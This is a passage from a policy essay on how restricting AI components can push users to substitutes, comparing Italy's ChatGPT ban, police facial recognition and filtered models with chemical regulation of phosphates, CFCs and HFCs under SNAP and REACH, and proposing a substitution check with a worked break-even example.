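Some people clearly looked for a way around Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs, which has a 100-point scale, was 52 points higher in Italy than expected, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. These figures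 don't show how many programmers got back into ChatGPT, because the economists had no daily data on VPN use and couldn't link the searches to particular people.

Programmers could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. To test for this, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. Some switching would produce a gap in that direction, but the gap is well within the statistical uncertainty, and they found no evidence of substantial switching.

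Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible during Italy's ban, but Bonabi and colleagues write that Claude launched in Europe in May 2024 and Bard in July 2023. If those launch dates are right, Italians had few close substitutes, and a ban on one chatbot today would probably lead to much more switching than Italy's did.

People who used a VPN substituted another route to the same product, much as police officers barred from running face searches might ask another department to run one. Those users were still sending their data to OpenAI, so the ban did not protect them. But it did get a response from the company within a month, which suggests that a restriction can put pressure on a supplier even while some customers evade it.

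### How well anyone examined the substitutes

The evidence from detergents is mixed. American companies were selling NTA before anyone had done much long-term research on it, and Procter & Gamble's early tests of polycarboxylates added little to public knowledge. But Canada monitored NTA closely as its use grew, and Danish officials commissioned a check of the likely substitutes before the EU set its limit.

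Other substitute chemicals have had less scrutiny. In the late 1990s, companies began replacing solvents suspected of causing cancer with 1-bromopropane. According to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*, reports of severe nerve damage among workers followed within months. *Project TENDR*, a consensus statement on chemicals and brain development, describes how manufacturers replaced one group of flame retardants with others that nobody had adequately assessed for effects on developing brains.

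How much anyone learns about an AI substitute depends heavily on who has access to it. Canadian scientists could test tap water without asking Procter & Gamble, but researchers would need the cooperation of Veritone or one of its customers to measure Track's error rates. Moonshot published a comparison that only it could make, while Veritone has published no error rates. The AI cases therefore support the claim about unexamined substitutes about as well as detergents do.

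### Whether the substitutes were worse

None of the main phosphate substitutes has proved worse overall than phosphate, but some doubt remains because the evidence is incomplete, for example on how many children caustic powders injured.

It was also hard to compare the harms of phthalates, a group of chemicals that make plastics flexible. Americans' exposure to the phthalate DEHP fell while their exposure to another, DiNP, rose. Critics pointed out that DiNP interferes less strongly with male hormones. In *Changing Trends in Phthalate Exposures*, Zota and Woodruff (2014) reply that its growing presence is still a concern, partly because its effects can add to those of other phthalates. A chemical that does less harm per dose can still do a lot of harm if exposure rises enough.

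Nobody has shown that a substitute in the AI cases is worse than what it replaced, but most have not been measured well enough to tell. Even a substitute that only restores the original capability can leave the public worse off if it is harder to supervise. For example, a model trained with little enough compute to fall below a regulatory threshold may be no more dangerous than one above it, but its developer may not have to report an accident.

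### Why there is no base rate

No study appears to have established how often replacements for restricted chemicals prove hazardous. To find out, researchers would need to list every restriction over some period, identify what replaced each chemical and test the replacements. Counting the well-known failures would not give the rate, because replacements that cause no trouble attract little attention.

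Dosunmu and colleagues give five examples of regrettable substitution, including 1-bromopropane and replacements for the "forever chemicals" PFOS and PFOA, but don't count the substitutions that succeeded. Their own research draws on documents and 31 interviews, which they say can't be used to estimate probabilities.

Official lists of hazardous chemicals don't settle whether a replacement is safe, because it may be missing from a list only because nobody has finished assessing it. According to *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)*, the European Commission estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 substances had known properties of very high concern. By June 2024, the EU's official list of such substances covered around 450.

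In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a minor or nonexistent risk. They agreed with the critics in four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and actions on saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

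The review covered only cases that someone had already called mistakes, so its 4 out of 88, about 5%, is not the error rate of regulation. It also used a strict definition, under which a case counts only if a government took regulatory action and scientists later became at least 67% confident that the suspected risk did not exist. The withdrawal of NTA might not qualify, since American manufacturers agreed to it at the Surgeon General's request.

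*The precautionary principle and risk‐risk tradeoffs* (2008) reviews cases in which solving one problem was supposed to have created another, and finds that only a small number hold up. In many of the cases reviewed, a safer alternative already existed when officials made the decision, and in some the new risk never appeared. This is a reason to distrust the familiar stories, but it doesn't establish how often restrictions create new risks, because the review started from cases that people had already singled out. There are too few restrictions on AI to calculate a rate for them.

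### Where the comparison with detergents weakens

Phosphate had several functions in detergent, all of them part of washing, whereas many AI components have largely unrelated uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, contrasts AI chips with uranium, which in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. A government can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, but it can't control AI chips as tightly without intruding on many legitimate users. The author, who advised the U.S. government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

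Substitution is more dangerous in AI than in detergents because rules have to leave room for legitimate uses, and improvements made for those uses can bring back the restricted capability. Likely substitutes are also harder to list in full. Detergent makers could name 15 candidates for the Danish study, but nobody can list everything that might make a model better at hacking.

AI substitutes also change much faster than detergent ingredients did. Zeolites remained the usual choice in Europe for decades, so researchers had time to study them. Moonshot announced a much stronger successor to Kimi K3 about three months after government institutes tested K3. A finding about one model may be out of date before a regulator can act on it. But researchers can test a model much faster than they can complete a two-year feeding study in rats, and a developer can correct a flaw in the next version.

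There is also no agreed dose at which AI becomes harmful. Toxicologists could set a limit for NTA in drinking water, but a score of 81% on a hacking test can't be converted into an expected number of attacks. Averages don't help much either, because one skilled attacker may do serious damage with a model that millions of people use harmlessly. AI has no equivalent of the risk quotients used to compare detergent ingredients, so a dangerous substitute is harder to recognize.

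The most serious difference is that nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas the supply of a chemical eventually runs out. Chemicals can still be hard to withdraw. *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public’s health* warns that exposure to a replacement may be widespread by the time anyone documents its hazards.

When a company runs software on its own servers, however, it can change or withdraw the software for every customer at once, which is faster than clearing detergent from shops and cupboards. A city can cancel its contract for Track, but that would not undo what the police had already learned.

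AI substitutes may also bring fewer surprises. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* notes that a replacement chemical sometimes replaces one hazard with another. Scientists studying NTA had to consider birth defects, cancer and metals in river mud, none of which had been a concern with phosphate. When a filtered model regains its hacking ability, regulators already know which capability to test for. This advantage is smaller for a product like Track, which works differently from facial recognition and may make different mistakes.

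Substitution in AI is likely to be easier to correct than it was with detergents if the new tool runs on a company's servers, but harder if the tool is an open-weight model.

### An objection that could defeat any restriction

The possibility that a substitute will do harm is not a sufficient argument against a restriction, because it applies to every restriction, including those on phosphate. Companies also have an interest in making this argument. Detergent makers used the alarm about NTA against phosphate laws, and Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents as evidence that some industries recruit scientists and politicians to dispute the risks of their products.

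The answer is to compare the substitute with leaving the original harm in place. Suppose that people stop using the restricted thing. Let *s* be the amount they use the substitute, relative to how much they used the original, and let *h* be the harm from each use of the substitute, relative to the original. The restriction reduces harm if

*s* × *h* < 1.

If every household switches to a builder that does a tenth as much harm per wash, the restriction removes 90% of the harm (1 × 0.1 = 0.1). If the police run three times as many coat searches as they used to run face searches, and each is half as intrusive, total intrusion rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). A full comparison would also count the drawbacks of the restriction itself, such as stiff clothes or medical research that a filtered model can't help with.

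A substitute can therefore be worth accepting even if it causes some harm. The 2008 review similarly concludes that the possibility of new risks is not a good argument against precaution, but that officials should always look for such risks and try to reduce them.

The detergent comparison doesn't answer every objection to restricting AI chips. thedavidsj accepts that some export controls and customer checks may be justified, and argues only against very strict control of the world's computing power, because whoever ran such a system would have enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The restriction would create this risk whatever people substituted for the chips. thedavidsj thinks the risk is probably greater than the one the controls would prevent, but estimates neither. The argument is much weaker against the thresholds in California and the EU, which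 mostly require developers to test and report.

### How a weak rule could lower safety

A rule can also leave people worse off than no rule if one company responds by doing less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue.

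In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Each of two companies can add to it at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added, and customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a rule, each company earns 2*x* − *x*² from its own contribution. This is highest when *x* is 1, so the finished product has a safety level of 2.

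| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Generalist must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

When the rule applies only to the specialist, the generalist can add no safety of its own and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum. The generalist loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in costs. The specialist earns much less but stays in the market because it still makes a profit. The final product is less safe than without the rule. Suitable minimums for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. A minimum somewhat above 2 would raise safety even if it applied only to the specialist, so the problem comes from a rule that is weak and covers only one company.

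The result holds only if the generalist was willing to invest in safety without a rule and the specialist can still make a profit. The model also assumes that customers reward safety, that a single number can represent it and that companies always comply. Laufer and colleagues find the effect under a wide range of costs and revenues but don't test it on real companies. Their finding is a reason to check how developers would respond to a rule on the businesses that use their models. For example, a developer might stop filtering out hacking material if the law made those businesses responsible for blocking dangerous requests.

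### What experts prefer

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 ways of reducing risks from AI. One was to restrict the capabilities of models in use, such as working independently on long tasks or browsing the web. Neither this measure nor filtering the training data is among the eight that the paper identifies as priorities.

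Most of the priorities are ways to find problems and respond to them. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be. One priority is closer to a limit on capabilities. Between 51% and 78% of the experts supported red lines, set by an outside body, that would immediately halt a model's development or release.

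These results don't mean the experts rejected capability restrictions. They considered a wide range of measures effective, and at least 91% thought each one was technically feasible. To become a priority, a measure also had to do well against four very different risks, including discrimination and harm to democracy. A measure such as filtering out hazardous biology is at a disadvantage because it targets only one of them.

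The survey also asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. Workarounds would matter much less under those conditions, so the ratings are a poor guide to how well a restriction would work once people looked for substitutes.

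## How to check substitutes before restricting an AI component

Some chemical laws already require someone to examine substitutes. The most developed program is the American one for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The United States and other countries agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. When Congress wrote the phase-out into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it added Section 612 to cover substitutes.

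### Advance notice and two lists

Section 612 prohibits replacing an ozone-depleting chemical with a substitute that EPA finds may be harmful, if EPA has identified a less risky alternative that is "currently or potentially available." EPA must publish lists of prohibited and safe substitutes for each use. Producers of substitutes for the most damaging chemicals must notify EPA at least 90 days before selling them for a significant new use, and give it their unpublished health and safety studies. Anyone can petition EPA to add a substance to a list or remove one, and EPA has 90 days to answer.

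EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1994) set up the Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP) program. Reviewers compare each substitute with the chemical it would replace and with other substitutes for the same use. EPA intended to restrict only substitutes significantly worse than the others, so a substitute doesn't have to be harmless. Reviewers consider effects on the atmosphere, toxicity to people and wildlife, fire risk, and cost. EPA declined to combine these into a single index, like the one Danish consultants later used for phosphate substitutes, because it wanted to be free to consider how good the data were.

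Several of EPA's choices in 1994 would work well for AI. It counted new equipment and methods as substitutes, as well as chemicals. For example, an electronics factory could stop cleaning circuit boards with a CFC by switching to a soldering material that makes cleaning unnecessary. EPA also reviewed substitutes already on sale, because it expected the phase-out to increase their use. Finally, it refused to approve a refrigerant blend just because each ingredient was acceptable on its own. When a blend leaks, its ingredients can evaporate at different rates, so a nonflammable blend can become flammable.

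The first reviews left out what the substitutes turn into in the environment, which had been one of Lederberg's worries about NTA. EPA thought such research would rarely change a decision, because the main comparison was with continued use of CFCs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) does require applicants to submit toxicity studies of a substitute's breakdown products.

SNAP is also a weaker barrier than its lists suggest. The current rule, *Agency review of SNAP submissions* in the eCFR, lets a company start selling a new substitute after 90 days even if EPA has not reached a decision. The 90 days begin only when EPA has adequate data, which at least gives companies a reason to supply it.

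### HFCs and the second switch

SNAP's hardest case was hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat. When EPA accepted some of them in 1994, it warned that rapid growth in their use could contribute to global warming, but judged that HFCs as a class posed less overall risk than CFCs.

The figures support that judgment. HFC-134a replaced CFC-12 in household refrigerators. NRDC, an American environmental group, gives the warming potential of HFC-134a as 1,300 and that of CFC-12 as 10,890, meaning that a kilogram of each causes that many times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The switch would have made warming worse only if emissions of HFC-134a had been more than eight times those of CFC-12. HFC-134a had therefore been examined and had a known drawback, but it was a large improvement on CFC-12.

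HFCs became common in the 1990s and 2000s, and EPA later concluded that other substitutes posed significantly less risk. In 2015 it prohibited some HFCs for certain uses in spray cans, car air conditioners, commercial refrigerators and foams. The rule applied even to manufacturers that had switched to HFCs years earlier, when EPA listed the chemicals as safe.

In *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA* (2017), two HFC producers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, challenged EPA in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. All three judges agreed that EPA had acted reasonably in changing its lists, but two ruled that it could not force manufacturers that had already switched to switch again.

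The dispute was over the word "replace" in Section 612, which covers the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals. EPA argued that a manufacturer replaces a CFC every time it uses the substitute. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that replacement happens once, just as one president replaces another on a particular day. A manufacturer that has already switched to HFCs therefore has no ozone-depleting chemical left to replace. EPA could still stop companies from switching from an ozone-depleting chemical to a prohibited HFC, but few companies, if any, still used ozone-depleting chemicals. Judge Robert Wilkins dissented on this point because he found the word ambiguous and EPA's reading reasonable.

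Kavanaugh called EPA's reading novel. In 1994, when EPA expected only minor changes to its lists, it told commenters that the section did not authorize it to review substitutes for chemicals that don't deplete ozone. But EPA's rule that year also took the opposite position, stating that companies replace ozone-depleting chemicals "each time a substitute is used."

The court left open whether EPA could withdraw an earlier approval retroactively. To do so, EPA would at least have to show that it had the authority, explain its change of position and give companies fair warning. In 2019 the same court applied the 2017 ruling to a second EPA rule on HFCs, according to Climate Case Chart's *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA*.

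The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, enacted in December 2020, gave EPA clear power to restrict HFCs. EPA used that power in October 2023 to restrict HFCs with high warming potential in aerosols, foams and refrigeration, 29 years after it had accepted HFCs with a warning. An AI law that approves a substitute should therefore state from the start that the regulator can withdraw the approval, including for people who have already switched.

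### Alternatives under REACH

In the EU, a company needs authorization to keep using certain substances of very high concern. REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) requires the applicant to submit an analysis of the alternatives, covering their risks and whether switching is technically and economically feasible. If the analysis shows that a suitable alternative is available, the applicant must also submit a plan and timetable for switching. Authorizations come up for review after a set time, when the holder must update the analysis. EPA had no equivalent opportunity to reconsider companies that had already switched to HFCs.

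An applicant has an interest in finding that no alternative will work. To counter this, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) holds an eight-week public consultation in which others, including companies that sell alternatives, can name options the applicant left out. A court ruling also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. ECHA explains that an applicant can't get authorization if it remains uncertain whether suitable alternatives exist. But the court allowed some leeway where an alternative exists in general but isn't feasible for that applicant.

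Authorization has been more lenient in practice than the text of the law. In *How to find and analyse alternatives in the Authorisation Process* (2018), the environmental group ChemSec complains that companies received authorizations even when alternatives existed, which rewarded slow companies and hurt those selling the alternatives. A company that stops using the listed substance no longer needs authorization for it, so it doesn't have to submit an analysis of what it uses instead. Unlike SNAP, authorization therefore tests the claim that no substitute will do rather than the substitute itself.

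### Restricting a whole group

A regulator can also restrict a group of similar chemicals together, so that users can't switch from one to another. The EU does this for phosphorus compounds in detergents, but its restriction on BPA in receipt paper did not cover BPS, a similar chemical.

The American HFC limits define the restricted group by a harmful property, warming potential. EPA (2026) says the AIM Act allows the agency to restrict listed substances "fully, partially, or on a graduated schedule" in each industry. For new supermarket refrigeration, the 2023 rule set a maximum warming potential of 150 or 300, depending on the equipment. A supermarket therefore could not comply by switching from one listed HFC to another with the same warming potential.

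A single rule for a group of substitutes saves work when the substitutes behave alike. In 1994 the EPA approved water-based cleaning products as a category after examining representative ingredients, so it didn't have to review every product. Doing the same for refrigerant blends would have been unsafe, because the danger came from combining the ingredients.

Users also need an acceptable substitute. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) raises the supermarket limit to 1,400 from January 2027 until 2032, on the grounds that the earlier rule offered too few options and too little time. EPA expects all its changes to the rule to save $976 million by 2050. NRDC (2026) challenged the changes in court in July, so judges may again rule on EPA's authority, this time to loosen a limit.

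### Finding the likely substitutes for an AI component

No AI regulator appears to have a routine procedure like SNAP's, but the chemical laws supply most of the steps for one.

A regulator should begin by writing down what the component does and who wants it done. ECHA quotes a common definition of chemical substitution that includes achieving the same function through technology or a change in organization. Police use facial recognition to find and follow suspects, so anything that helps them do that is a possible substitute, even if it doesn't analyze faces. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to identify precisely the harm they want to prevent. A regulator who knows both the function and the harm can better predict which substitutes people will turn to and judge whether those substitutes matter.

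The list of substitutes should start with those already in use, since people usually turn to them first. It should also include older versions of the same model, other suppliers, combinations such as a filtered model connected to a search engine, and people doing the work by hand. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting automated decisions for bias could mean a return to human decision-makers, who are also biased.

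Developers, their competitors and users can suggest possible substitutes in a public consultation like ECHA's. But someone who plans to evade a rule has no reason to reveal how, so the regulator should also pay an outside team to spend a few weeks trying to get the same result without the restricted component.

The regulator can then rank the candidates by how many people are likely to adopt them, how much harm they could do and how easily officials could detect their use. Ease of detection is a separate criterion because a hidden substitute is hard to correct later. Smuggled chips, for example, are harder to supervise than rented ones. The regulator should use the ranking only to decide what to test first. A candidate with no data should rank near the top, because otherwise the least-studied option will look safest.

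### Testing the leading candidates

The leading substitutes should go through the same tests as the restricted component, under the same conditions. If a city bans facial recognition because it misidentifies some groups more often than others, the city should measure Track's errors for those groups before its police buy it. If the concern is that software reveals where people go, an accuracy test is not enough, because more accurate tracking would make that problem worse.

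Testers also need to try the system the way determined users would. For a filtered model, that means giving it search tools, many attempts at each question and some further training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it failed a test. One is that the test task is a good stand-in for the dangerous one. If a model can do the dangerous task in a way the testers didn't foresee, failing the test proves little. Another is that the testers got the model to perform at its best. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and outside experts to review them.

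They would also stop development when the justification is inadequate. A regulator that held only the substitute to this standard would favor whatever is already on sale, much as the proposal to require proof that every ingredient in phosphate-free detergents was safe would have favored phosphate. SNAP avoids this by comparing the substitute with the original.

### Writing the rule and watching what follows

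Where possible, the rule should name the function or a group of components that cause the same harm. For example, it could require a warrant for all tracking through a city's cameras. But a broader rule is likely to restrict more legitimate uses.

SNAP's two intermediate categories could help here. EPA can attach conditions to a substitute's use, or accept it only for narrow uses where nothing else works. In the second case, the user must keep a record of the alternatives it considered. A city could similarly require a warrant to search recorded video by clothing, and allow live searches only in emergencies such as a missing child.

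The rule should also require notice of a switch. Under SNAP, this duty falls on whoever first puts the substitute on the market in its final form, which may be the chemical's manufacturer, a company that mixes it into a product or occasionally a user. In AI, the company that makes the last change is often not the one that built the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that these later developers can add capabilities or weaken safeguards, sometimes by accident. They may know too little about the original model to judge the risk, and its developer can't foresee every change. Williams and colleagues recommend placing some duties on the original developer first, then adding targeted rules for later developers if they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

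The duty to report should depend on a test result when a capability can return without anyone intending it, because a duty to report deliberate switches would miss such cases. For example, a rule could require a developer that has filtered out hacking material to rerun a standard hacking test after each major update and report any score above a set level.

SNAP exempts a substitute if an industry uses 10,000 pounds or less of it a year. AI rules also need an exemption for small users, because otherwise thousands of hobbyists would have to file reports. But the exemption should depend on what the system can do as well as on how many people use it.

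Once the rule is in force, the regulator should measure how much people use the substitutes, preferably with data the seller doesn't control, as Canadian scientists did when they tested tap water for NTA. It should say in advance what would make it tighten the rule, such as a substitute passing a certain share of use. It should also say what would make it relax the rule, such as a second laboratory failing to find the harm. NTA might have stayed in American detergents if officials had set a condition like that in 1970.

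### The break-even sum

The condition *s* × *h* < 1 also shows how harmful a substitute would have to be before a restriction backfired. If a share *s* of the original use moves to the substitute and the rest stops, the restriction reduces harm as long as the substitute's relative harm stays below a limit:

*h* < 1 ÷ *s*.

If 60% of the use moves, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, so the restriction helps unless the substitute is at least two-thirds more harmful than the original. If 90% moves, the limit is only about 1.11. The regulator only needs good evidence of whether *h* is above or below the limit.

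If there are several substitutes, the regulator multiplies each one's share by its relative harm and adds the results. The total has to be below 1. Continued illegal use of the original also counts, with a relative harm of 1.

### An invented example: chatbots that remember teenagers

This example and its numbers are invented. A government is considering barring long-term memory in companion chatbots for minors. These chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner, and long-term memory lets them store personal details from one conversation and use them in later ones. Officials worry that teenagers become dependent on a chatbot that seems to know them. Teenagers want a companion that remembers their lives, and the companies want teenagers to keep using their chatbots.

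The officials identify three likely substitutes. Teenagers could keep one conversation going for months so that the earlier messages stay in the model's context. They could save notes about past chats and paste them into each new one. They could also claim to be adults and open accounts that still have memory but lack the safeguards for minors.

Researchers run the same month-long tests on each option and estimate its harm per hour of use, compared with the original component. A small trial of the ban suggests how much of every 100 hours of the component's current use would move to each option.

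| Where the use goes | Hours | Harm per hour | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 35 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Pasted notes | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Adult account | 15 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| The use stops | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 56.5 |

The original harm was 100, so the ban would cut it by 43.5%. Sixty percent of the use moves to substitutes, where its average harm is 56.5 ÷ 60, or about 0.94, well below the limit of 1.67. The least certain figure is the harm from adult accounts, because teenagers who lie about their age are hard to study. If the other numbers are right, that figure would have to exceed 4.4 before the ban increased total harm.

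The long conversation does the most harm in total, so the officials consider a rule based on function, which would bar a chatbot from carrying personal details from one day to the next by any method the company controls. Suppose this removes 30 of the 35 hours. If half of those hours stop and half move to adult accounts, the total harm is 4 + 6 + 45 = 55, hardly better than before. If two-thirds move, the total rises to 62.5. The wider rule reduces harm more than the narrow one only if fewer than about 53% of the removed hours go to adult accounts.

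In this case, a broader rule could push teenagers toward the most harmful option, which is also the hardest to see. Better age checks might do more good, but people would have to give up some privacy. The officials could also adopt the narrow ban and agree to review it if time on adult accounts reaches 30 hours. Total harm at that point would be 79, still below the original 100, so they would have time to act.

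The table leaves out some effects. Memory might help a chatbot notice that a teenager has mentioned self-harm several times, and the ban would remove that benefit. The table also assigns zero harm to use that stops, which assumes that teenagers do something harmless instead. Putting a number on dependence would be much harder in practice than comparing the warming potentials of two gases.

### How a check can fail

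Much of the evidence will come from the companies that sell the substitutes. Section 612 partly addresses this by requiring producers to hand over their unpublished studies. A company under SNAP review must also tell EPA about critical new information within 10 days of learning it. An AI regulator would need similar powers, along with enough access to repeat some of the tests itself. Competitors can also help, as Chemours and Honeywell, two other chemical companies, did when they supported EPA in *Mexichem*. But their evidence needs checking too, since they may gain from a restriction.

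A slow check can be useless in AI, where a much stronger model may arrive within months. The regulator could publish a quick first assessment along with the restriction and finish the detailed tests later. It also has to decide whether sales can begin if it misses its own deadline. SNAP allows them to, which is reasonable for software that a company can change or withdraw. For an open-weight model, the better default is to hold the release until the regulator decides, because nobody can recall the copies.

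Some substitutes will be missing from the list. SNAP doesn't cover every substitute either, because EPA exempted chemicals that replace a substitute which doesn't deplete ozone. If a company moves from a CFC to an HFC and then to something else, the last switch may not need a SNAP review. Other laws may cover that switch, but AI may have no other law that does. A reporting duty based on a component's function would still apply however many times people replaced the component.

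Even a regulator that discovers it missed a harmful substitute may not be allowed to act. EPA had this problem with HFCs, although it had foreseen the harm. Companies also invest in approved substitutes, so they will resist a later change. Temporary approvals, like REACH authorizations, make clear from the start that the decision may change.

### Who could run such a check in 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, run its own tests on the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The AI Office could use these powers to compare a restricted model with its likely substitutes without relying entirely on published results.

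The AI Office is also limited because its main powers cover general-purpose models, so national authorities would mostly handle a specialized product like Track. Williams and colleagues report that the office expected very few later developers to fall under the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission could still include a substitution check in the impact assessment it writes before proposing a law, as it did for phosphates in 2010.

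The British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3 have the technical skill to compare models, but they are not regulators and can't order a developer to change a model. California's Department of Technology could use its annual review of the state's frontier AI law to check whether the compute threshold still covers the kinds of training developers use, though only the legislature can change the law.

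American states would have trouble doing a full study for every rule. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. A legislature could ask for a short list of likely substitutes with every bill and test them only when a bad substitute could do serious or permanent harm.

Cities can start by setting conditions on what they buy. San Francisco's supervisors could refuse to approve a surveillance technology until the vendor has let an independent laboratory measure the technology's errors, though they would first have to resume reviewing such technology before the police use it.
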